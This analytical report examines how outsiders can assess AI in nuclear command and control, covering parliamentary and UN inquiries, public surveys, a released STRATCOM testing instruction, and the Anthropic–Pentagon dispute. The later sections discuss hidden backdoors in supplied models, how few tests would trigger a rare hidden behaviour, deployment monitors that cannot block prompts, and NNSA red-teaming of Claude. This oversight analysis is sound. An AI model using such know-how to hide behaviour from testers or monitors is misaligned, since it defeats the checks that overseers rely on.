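People without access to a classified system can still explain how similar systems fail. Many of the weaknesses that the Lords and the General Assembly listed, including tampered training data and excessive trust in a machine's output, are well known from civilian AI. An open call can bring this knowledge to legislators who lack it. It is much less likely to uncover a particular fault, for the same reason that Strategic Command's requests were unlikely to do so. If 70 independent submissions each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of identifying a given flaw in British NC3, the chance that at least one would find it would be only about 7 per cent.

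Open calls have been more useful for finding out how governments supervise AI. The Lords inquiry obtained a written answer to its recommendations and a promise to publish the ethics panel's papers, because the committee could ask about a specific body and the ministry had to respond in public. The UN consultation had a wider reach, but its question was general, so governments had more room to choose what to discuss.

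A future inquiry could therefore ask narrower questions, such as whether any machine-learning model interprets warning data, whether the same model handles both infrared and radar, and whether anyone outside the command that operates it has tested it. A government might reasonably refuse to answer the first two, because a "yes" would tell an enemy that the model was worth trying to fool. Answering the third would reveal much less. A minister could say that an independent team had tested every such model the government uses, if any, without confirming that one exists. Outsiders would still have to trust the minister, but a false statement to Parliament on so specific a point would be riskier for the minister than a general assurance of human control.

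## Independent analysts working from public and released documents

Unlike the House of Lords and the UN, independent analysts usually cannot put questions to governments, so they work from official publications and documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They compare budgets with testimony, new manuals with old ones, and contracts with speeches. They can learn a good deal this way about how nuclear command works, but much less about how well it performs.

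### A survey of the public record

The broadest recent survey of American NC3 is *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), which the Federation of American Scientists published in January 2026. Peter Hays teaches at George Washington University and used to advise the Pentagon on space policy. His 207 footnotes mostly cite congressional testimony, posture reviews, GAO audits, the Pentagon's nuclear handbook and studies by other research organisations. He also uses declassified memos about the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, and part of a 2001 nuclear war plan that is now on a public website. He relies on published material rather than interviews, so readers can check most of his claims.

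Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3, but an unclassified study can show only that no such decision is public. His examples of military AI come from related programmes. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from clutter, and the Air Force has a battle-management system that uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Hays notes that the Air Force has not formally brought that system into nuclear operations. An outsider can learn from such programmes what engineers might offer a warning centre, but not what the centre uses.

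Hays sorts possible uses into three levels of risk. The highest includes AI that launches weapons without human authorisation and opaque models that drive a decision to launch on warning. The lowest includes maintenance schedules and training simulators. The middle level is the most instructive, because it includes failures that nobody would recognise as handing over control. For example, software that reroutes messages around damaged links might unintentionally leave a key official out of a conference, and so deprive them of a say in the decision. Hays also puts routine monitoring of early-warning sensors in the lowest level, which is doubtful because a model that reported a faulty sensor as healthy could make a false warning more believable.

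Hays also suggests building three independent AI systems, one for daily use and two kept in isolation until an alert, so that officers could see where they disagreed. This would expose an error unique to one model but do little about an error that all three had learned from the same simulated attacks. He proposes a national authority to certify AI for NC3 and recertify it whenever a model or its surroundings changed significantly. He would include independent civilian experts, whereas the federation's memo on a risk framework left assessment to government offices.

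He is especially useful to other outsiders where he marks the limits of the public record:

- Certification: The satellites for missile warning, protected communications and detecting nuclear explosions have passed a formal process intended to keep errors out of nuclear command. The rules for that process are classified.
- Weapon locks: No unclassified details are available about modern permissive action links.
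- Alert levels: Official information about the military's readiness levels is classified.
- Response to an attack: Outsiders do not know whether American plans depend mainly on launching when sensors report an attack, launching after the first explosions, or waiting until the attack is over.
- Mobile command posts: Very little is public about command systems that can move on the ground.

The certification rules matter most for AI because they would show what a learning system must demonstrate to pass and whether any could. Hays reports that the military is rapidly deploying new satellite networks that may contribute to NC3 but have no nuclear certification. Without the rules, he cannot determine how much weight officers should give to data from these networks.

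The survey also contains mistakes that can be found using public sources. Hays calls the president the sole authority over nuclear use in his introduction, but later gives "ultimate legal authority" to the president and the defense secretary together. The Congressional Research Service says the president doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Hays also writes that the Pentagon issued its guidance on using two independent sensors in response to the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, but the handbook he cites dates from 2020.

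The survey's list of acronyms includes SHARC, described as an AI tool for assessing NC3 after a strike. The entry has no source and the survey never mentions SHARC again, so it is not good evidence that such a tool exists. Many of the survey's web links carry a tag showing that someone reached them through ChatGPT. That is a good reason to open a link before relying on it, though it does not make the links wrong.

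### Conversations with experts and contract records

Some analysts talk to experts as well as reading documents. Sylvia Mishra and Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) for a workshop they held in Washington that April. Their reviewers included staff of Scale AI, which works for the Pentagon, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Such experts can correct an outsider's misunderstandings and point to documents that a search would miss. But readers cannot check what was said in conversation, and some of the experts may have a commercial interest in the conclusions.

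Mishra and Reiner's most concrete example is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. They present it as an aid to early warning of nuclear attack. However, NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, and they do not establish that Pathfinder helps determine whether a nuclear attack is under way. If it does, an assessor would want to know how it combines the sensors, because two-sensor confirmation depends on keeping the infrared and radar evidence separate.

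Mishra and Reiner also compare official language over time. The 2018 posture review did not mention AI and promised only new technologies for displaying information and analysing data. In 2025 General Cotton told Congress that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Mishra and Reiner conclude that integration is gaining momentum. The comparison is good evidence that officials have become more willing to talk about AI, but weaker evidence of changes in the equipment itself. Cotton spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that adoption was still incomplete.

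Analysts disagree partly because they define AI differently. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based missile-warning software as AI, so in their account AI has been part of nuclear systems for decades. Hays calls the same software automation and treats machine learning as a much bigger change. Both can be right about the equipment, so a reader who compares only their main claims will overestimate their disagreement.

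In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reached a more alarming conclusion. Drawing on contract records and commanders' statements, it argues that the kind of AI behind American strikes on Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. It focuses on "left of launch" operations, in which a military uses cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Its main documentary evidence is a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus Power for an AI platform for strategic decision-making. According to a trade magazine, the company also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client.

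The contract is evidence that the Air Force is paying for predictions to inform strategic decisions, but it does not prove that anyone has connected the platform to nuclear forces. Its description refers to defence and national security in general, not to nuclear command, and tracking another country's launches is intelligence work. Shanahan's warning about the systems around NC3 still applies, because leaders in a crisis might receive such predictions without knowing that a model made them.

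The New Republic reports that the company's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The article suggests this may not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. The figure means little unless readers know what the product was predicting. If a country launched missiles on one day in a hundred, a program that predicted "no launch" every day would be right 99 per cent of the time but useless. An assessor would need separate counts of missed launches and false alarms.

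The company told Politico that it had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation. If that is true, the same kind of product can also make a mistaken strike less likely, but the company is describing its own success.

### A released instruction on nuclear testing

Freedom-of-information requests can produce better evidence than contract titles. In October 2018 the Nautilus Institute asked Strategic Command for documents on NC3. Two years later it received a redacted copy of Strategic Instruction 526-01, which tells the armed services how to test nuclear weapon systems and report the results. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays of the federation's survey), examines the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026).

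Under the instruction, planners estimate how likely a weapon is to reach its target by multiplying four probabilities: that it survives until launch, works, gets through the enemy's defences, and does not hit the ground on the way. They then multiply the result by the probability that the explosion does the desired damage.

The instruction also defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary to carry it out. This covers the period from when a command centre transmits the order to when the weapon is released, and includes receiving, decoding and authenticating the message and unlocking the weapon. The services must estimate this probability to identify weaknesses and trends, but it is not part of a weapon's reliability or the calculation of whether the weapon will arrive.

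Hayes considers it a serious gap that the calculation keeps a missile's reliability separate from the chance that its crew receives and acts on the order. In his example, these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, which gives a combined probability of 0.765, so anyone who looked only at the missile would be too confident. The arithmetic is correct, and the separation is one of the most important things the released document reveals. But planners who keep the two figures apart in one calculation may still consider both elsewhere, and the document does not show what commanders or presidents are told.

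The instruction also describes the tests themselves:

- If possible, every flight test should begin with a practice launch order, so that the test covers the communications and the crew as well as the missile. Otherwise the services may test each stage separately.
- Twice a year, Air Force crews go through the procedures for launching Minuteman missiles, including turning the keys, without firing. Hayes takes this detail from press reports.
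- In radio tests called Giant Ball, an aircraft checks its connections to the land-based missile force. Over 12 months, a rate of 99 per cent earns a green grade and anything below 96 per cent a red one.
- After the initial tests have established a weapon's reliability, the services must test enough each year to detect a given decline from the previous year's figure.
- The test records must give the reasons for failures and explain why any results were left out of the calculation.

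Those records would be very valuable to an outside assessor, but they are not public. Strategic Command also withheld the required number of tests, the confidence levels, the size of decline that the tests must detect, and the reliability figures. It withheld some unclassified passages too, on the theory that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. That theory has some merit here, because an enemy who knew how many tests the services ran and what decline they were looking for could estimate how confident American planners are in their missiles.

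Each service may choose how to calculate the reliability of its command procedures, subject to Strategic Command's approval. Hayes warns that this makes the results hard to compare. Suppose a service has run 200 tests and the only two failures came in the last 20. A cumulative average gives 99 per cent, while an average of the last 20 tests gives 90 per cent. Both are correct, but a reader who does not know which method was used could miss a recent fault or overreact to two unlucky tests. A service can also ask for a waiver if it cannot run enough tests, and outsiders do not know how often services do this.

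Hayes concludes that such figures may give commanders false confidence and make a president more inclined to use nuclear weapons. He draws on Ashton Carter, a physicist and later defense secretary, who argued in 1987 that nobody could give a meaningful single probability that nuclear communications would work in a war. Connections would come and go as explosions disrupted radio signals, aircraft moved out of range and generators ran out of fuel, and every estimate would depend on too many assumptions.

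Carter's argument is a strong reason not to treat peacetime grades as predictions of wartime performance. The grades still have some use, because a radio link that often fails in peacetime needs repair however it would perform in a war. The further claim about presidents is speculative, since nothing in the passages Hayes quotes shows that a president has seen these figures or would act differently because of them.

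Hayes adds that the instruction has no measures for AI, such as false-alarm rates, resistance to deceptive inputs, or how long officers take to respond to a model's advice. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised it since June 2020. Even a revised version might not cover AI in early warning, because the instruction measures command procedures only once an order goes out, which is the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

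### What the missing numbers would change

An assessor needs the withheld numbers because a small difference in the reliability of each link can make a large difference to the whole chain. To take invented figures, suppose a launch order must pass through five links in a row that fail independently. If each link works 99 per cent of the time, which would earn a green grade in the Giant Ball tests, the order gets through with probability 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent. If each works 95 per cent of the time, a red grade, the probability falls to about 77 per cent.

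The real system sends launch orders over several routes at once. With two independent routes that each work 77 per cent of the time, at least one works about 95 per cent of the time. An outsider who multiplied the reliability of every known link would therefore underestimate the system's reliability, while one who treated every route as independent could overestimate it, because one cyberattack or power failure might cut several. Nobody can choose between these estimates without knowing what the routes share.

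The number of tests matters as much as the success rate. An official could truthfully tell Congress that a link had never failed, whether it had been tested 30 times or 300. If the link's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the trials rule out only failure rates above that. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

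Some parts of NC3 can never have 300 full trials. According to Hayes, the Air Force launches a missile through its airborne control system about once a year, so 300 launches would take about three centuries. Most of the evidence about that system has to come from radio tests and simulated launches. The same calculation applies to an AI model that has made no mistakes in a few dozen exercises. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real event, but peacetime trials do not include nuclear explosions.

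### Arguments that need no secret data

Some arguments do not depend on what classified files contain. Paul Scharre, a military-AI analyst, has asked what training data exist for nuclear war. Nuclear-armed states have never attacked one another with nuclear weapons, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki came before missile warning systems existed. A security clearance would not give an analyst access to records of such a war, because none has happened.

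How far this argument reaches depends on what the model is for.

| Task | Real data that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a radio or antenna will fail | Years of ordinary use and repair | Failures during a nuclear attack |
| Recognising a missile launch | Many missile tests and space launches | A mass attack, with deception and damaged sensors |
| Predicting how an enemy would respond to a nuclear strike | Past crises, exercises and war games | Any exchange of nuclear weapons |

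The argument is therefore weak against a maintenance tool and very strong against a program said to forecast escalation. Hays suggests that AI could help leaders in a crisis by simulating how an adversary might react to an American move. Developers could generate millions of simulations, but each would reflect somebody's assumptions about how leaders behave. More simulations would make the model better at reproducing those assumptions, but not necessarily at predicting a real enemy. Testers would also lack real cases to compare with the model's predictions.

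Supporters of AI can fairly reply that no officer has experienced a nuclear war either, so the lack of data does not prove that people would do better. But an officer can notice that a situation is unlike anything in training and ask for more information, while a model may give a confident answer to an input it was never prepared for.

Because real attacks are rare, even an excellent warning system would usually be wrong when it reported one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, that the system never misses one, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. False alarms are then ten times as common as attacks, so a warning has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis the chance of an attack is higher, so the same warning is more likely to be real. Outsiders can use this reasoning to explain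 why false-alarm rates matter, but they need the secret rates to judge how much a particular warning should count.

Analysts also learn from accidents elsewhere. Hays cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case in which speed left too little time to check first impressions. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The case is therefore good evidence that people under stress can misread accurate information, but it does little to show that they trust machines too much. Analysts also can't use it to estimate a failure rate for a warning centre, because the staff there have different equipment and training.

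### Russia, China, Britain and France

Outsiders know much less about other countries, because they have few manuals, posture reviews or commanders' statements to compare.

The best-known Russian system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to send launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers have described it to Western writers. Their accounts are useful evidence about its original purpose, but outsiders cannot establish its current condition or how much of it runs automatically. Western journalists often call it a doomsday machine, which suggests more automation than outsiders can demonstrate.

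Analysts have better evidence about China's weapons than about its software. The Pentagon has reported Chinese tests in July and August 2021 of a vehicle that went partly around the Earth before gliding towards its target. Hays uses these tests to argue that American radars have a gap to the south. Other countries can observe such tests but not new software in a Chinese warning centre. Saltini and colleagues think China's command system has less old equipment to work around, which could make AI easier to add. This is a reason to expect faster adoption, but it doesn't show that faster adoption has happened.

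Hays writes that the United States must anticipate increasingly sophisticated AI in Russian and Chinese nuclear command. This is prudent advice for planners, who might otherwise be caught unprepared. But if other analysts repeat it as a finding, it could encourage American officials to adopt AI to keep up with systems that may not exist. Russian and Chinese planners reading American statements could make the same mistake.

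Britain has disclosed that each new prime minister writes letters to the captains of its missile submarines with instructions in case all communication is lost. Hays notes that there is no public evidence of an American equivalent. The practice means that a British captain might have to act on an order written years earlier, but the disclosure includes nothing about software.

An analyst can conclude from France's law on government control and its part in the 2022 pledge that French governments want people to control the critical steps. These sources don't show whether a model already processes some of the information those people receive.

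For all these states, outsiders mostly have evidence of policy. Mishra and Reiner write that most nuclear-armed states require human judgement and authorisation for nuclear use. They also describe AI in Israeli and Ukrainian military operations, but these are conventional. Neither kind of evidence can establish how the warning centres in Moscow or Beijing work.

### Testing inferences against later disclosures

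Later releases sometimes let outsiders check earlier conclusions. Borning argued that designers cannot foresee every event that might look like an attack. The missile-warning instruction that Strategic Command released in 2018 supports his argument, since it treats anomalous reports as always possible. It does not show how often such reports occur.

Analysts may keep repeating an explanation for years after a correction becomes public. Borning accepted that a test tape caused the November 1979 alert, but a declassified letter from NORAD's commander later undercut that explanation. In 2026 Hays still calls the incident a "training tape error", although he cites the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on the alerts.

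Because the field has few specialists, analysts risk repeating one another's claims. Hayes cites the survey by Hays, who cites the primer by Mishra and Reiner, who thank Hayes and Scharre for their advice. Both Hays and The New Republic also rely on Shanahan. Specialists can reasonably consult one another, and their agreement on an argument still carries weight because readers can follow the reasoning. But when they agree on a fact about secret equipment, it may come from a single source, so readers should trace it to the original document before treating it as confirmed.

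## AI companies whose models run on classified networks

Independent analysts rarely see the software inside a secret system or the records of its use. An AI company whose model runs on a classified network knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but it lacks the government's knowledge of what officers ask the model and what they do with the answers. Much of this arrangement became public in 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sued the Pentagon in a dispute over how the military may use them.

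Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. It does not mention nuclear command, but it does not say the list is complete. Shanahan worries about intelligence and planning tools because their output could reach leaders in a nuclear crisis.

### Before and after delivery

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process, mostly from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut:

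1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier baselines and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests.
3. Once the Pentagon has approved the model, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.
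4. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the tests again.

In an April filing, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" either, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

This arrangement has a safety advantage because officers use exactly the model that the testers approved, but the developer learns of a failure only if the government reports it. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The company has a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. The clearance lets it support classified projects but not see how the military uses Claude.

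Anthropic told the court that a deployed model cannot degrade on its own. That is true of the model itself, but its answers can still get worse if the world changes. A model trained on data about one generation of missiles may misjudge the next, and Anthropic would not see the prompts that revealed the problem. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. A supplier in Anthropic's position could report only the incidents the Pentagon had told it about.

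### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic also set limits on use in its contracts. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and depended on the Pentagon to respect them.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that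 the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing military operations.

The government's main reason was that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

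Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy, and Anthropic said private companies should not take part in operational decisions. Still, commanders would have only minutes in a missile attack, too little time for such a call, so the Pentagon had good reason to want any exceptions settled in advance.

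On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day.

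Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation was dated 2 March, after the announcement. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might "drift", and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Instead, it argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a model before delivery.

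That possibility is harder to rule out by testing. If a hidden change affected one relevant prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 such prompts would have only about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it, and the testers might not notice a subtly wrong answer. But this difficulty applies to every company that supplies a large model, and the memo gave no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with one.

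Michael's grounds included a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A developer has to ask how a model is being used to find out whether the model is suited to that use. If the government treats such questions as a sign of hostility, developers will ask fewer of them.

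### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California judge set aside the designation under that law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude only days before calling it a threat. Michael had also written to Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

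The other law refers to "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

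The two courts also disagreed about whether the ban was retaliation. The California judge relied on the timing of the punishment, a day after Amodei's public refusal, and on officials' complaints about the company's rhetoric. The D.C. Circuit attributed the ban to the contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy about AI safety. Both explanations fit part of the record. The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier, but not why Hegseth at first forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

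The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though other federal agencies may still use it (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The outcome is not yet final. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

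The D.C. Circuit also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and costly system-by-system review of Claude's uses. Such a review might have given overseers with security clearances a list of what the model was doing, which the public inventories of federal AI don't provide because they exclude national security systems. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, citing Defense One, reports that operators would have to check that the models replacing Claude worked as the military expected. Claude's good test results would help little, because another company's model may fail on different inputs.

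### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump announced the ban, but had not yet signed a formal contract, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlet called the conditions "functionally identical" to those Anthropic had wanted, but the wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic wanted to rule out lethal autonomous warfare whether or not a rule required human control.

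OpenAI argues that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. That could soon matter, because Michael told senators in May 2026 that the directive needs updating. On 2 March OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and announced that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

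OpenAI relies more on technical controls than Anthropic did. It plans to run the model only in the cloud, with its own safeguards, including classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as permitted and forbidden). OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the government, and its cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI claims these measures would let it verify for itself that the Pentagon was respecting the limits.

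| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during use | A monitor that cannot block prompts and whose scores Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Company staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop" |
| Autonomous weapons | Anthropic insisted on a ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban on independently directing them where existing rules require human control |
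| Nuclear weapons | Not named in either of the restrictions that Anthropic insisted on | Not mentioned |

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, for which he later apologised. OpenAI criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and the court record largely confirms that Anthropic did so. If OpenAI's cleared staff can see how the Pentagon uses the model, they will know more than Anthropic's staff did. But OpenAI has not published which records they may read, whether they can stop a use, or whom they may tell about a problem. Its stated remedy for a violation is to end the contract.

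Even full access to the prompts might not show OpenAI's staff how a model's answers are used. An analyst might ask a model to summarise reports of activity at a missile base, which no classifier would have reason to block. Staff could read the question and the answer without knowing that the summary would go to a president deciding whether to launch.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms would keep a model out of NC3. OpenAI also forbids using its system to take over high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. This would probably stop a model from ordering a nuclear strike, because only the president may do that. But a model could still inform the president's decision, as it could under the American and Chinese pledge of human control. Anthropic's two exceptions would not prevent this either, though a missile launched by software without any human action would presumably count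 as an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's decision not to run models on "edge" devices, such as drones, would not keep them out of NC3, because command centres can connect to a secure cloud.

OpenAI would have more of the power that the government said it feared in Anthropic's hands. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but OpenAI expects to update its classifiers while the military uses the system. The National Law Review warns that under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a supplier could be considered a risk just because it can send software updates. Being able to observe and correct its model makes a company more useful as a check, but also gives the Pentagon more grounds to exclude it.

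### Testing Claude for nuclear risk

In a separate project, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA did this work in a top secret environment and that the pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

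Anthropic could not easily have done this alone. It said in a statement, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes the risks hard for a private company to evaluate. Staff without access to that information may not recognise a dangerous answer, and NNSA's experts, who can, cannot freely share the facts that make it dangerous.

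In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how the two sides made it:

1. NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which Anthropic used to develop the classifier. The company could thus work from signs of a dangerous conversation instead of from weapon designs.
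2. The developers wrote more than 300 synthetic prompts to test the classifier, so that they did not have to use customers' conversations.
3. NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly, and helped to refine it.

The classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests, or about 288 times in 300. Chance alone could have moved the result of a test this size by about two percentage points either way. NNSA's check is the strongest part of the design, because a company testing its own classifier could have made the same mistake in both the classifier and the answers used to score it. But NNSA also wrote the indicators, and if it left one out because the indicator itself would reveal a secret, the classifier might miss conversations of that kind.

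Like Rhombus Power's accuracy figure, the 96 per cent combines missed dangers with false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal when almost every conversation is harmless. If half of 300 test prompts were harmless and the classifier wrongly flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be almost 2 per cent, or nearly 20,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations. A small test can show that the classifier is promising, but not how many flags the company's reviewers would have to handle.

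Anthropic has used the classifier on Claude traffic and reported that early data suggested it worked well on real conversations. It also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The method might be useful for NC3, although these tests did not measure whether Claude would recognise a missile attack. Strategic Command's experts could list the signs of a bad warning assessment, and a company could use the list to invent cases for cleared officers to mark. The company would learn about its model's weaknesses without seeing real sensor data, although the invented cases might differ from a real attack.

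The contract dispute also disrupted Anthropic's work with NNSA. On 2 March 2026 NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these covered the nuclear-risk tests. The California judge blocked enforcement of Trump's order later that month.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, and a White House accord on AI provided for external auditors. Neither measure is known to cover classified deployments. A company cannot give outsiders access to those deployments on its own, because the government decides who receives a clearance and who may access its networks.

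An evaluator working inside Anthropic could examine how the company trains a model and check, before delivery, whether anyone has built in a hidden behaviour. That would help answer the Pentagon's remaining charge against the company. But the evaluator could not read the military's prompts or the monitor's risk scores, because Anthropic cannot read them either. If the Pentagon agreed, an evaluator with a clearance might learn more at OpenAI, from the classifiers and the cleared staff. An auditor who checked only a company's internal controls would learn even less about how officers rely on a model's advice.

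An evaluator of a model used in a warning centre would need the developer's knowledge of the model, the military's test results, records of how officers use the model, and permission to publish at least a conclusion. The Pentagon could arrange all of this by contract, and might find it easier to trust an evaluator not paid by the supplier. Neither OpenAI's published terms nor the process described in the Anthropic case provides for such an evaluator.

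## Methods for checking a secret system without disclosing it

Outside evaluators of a military AI model would need access that governments rarely give. Warhead inspections pose a similar problem, because a state may want to prove to a foreign inspector that an object is a genuine warhead without revealing how it is built. Physicists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and some of their methods could help outsiders assess AI in nuclear command and control.

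### Information barriers

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to put plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring. Some of this material was still in classified forms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so the two countries could not let IAEA inspectors learn the classified details.

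In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recounts how the parties looked for an instrument that could measure classified material freely but could not extract anything secret from it. They found none and settled on information barriers, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), by a joint team from American and Russian institutes and the IAEA, describes systems for checking classified plutonium. The equipment would use gamma rays and neutrons to check three attributes: whether a container held plutonium, whether it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as weapons plutonium does), and whether the plutonium's mass exceeded an agreed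 minimum.

The parties considered verifying that each item was a warhead or a particular component, but this raised much greater security concerns. They agreed instead to accept classified material without establishing whether it came from a warhead. A pass would show only that a container held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

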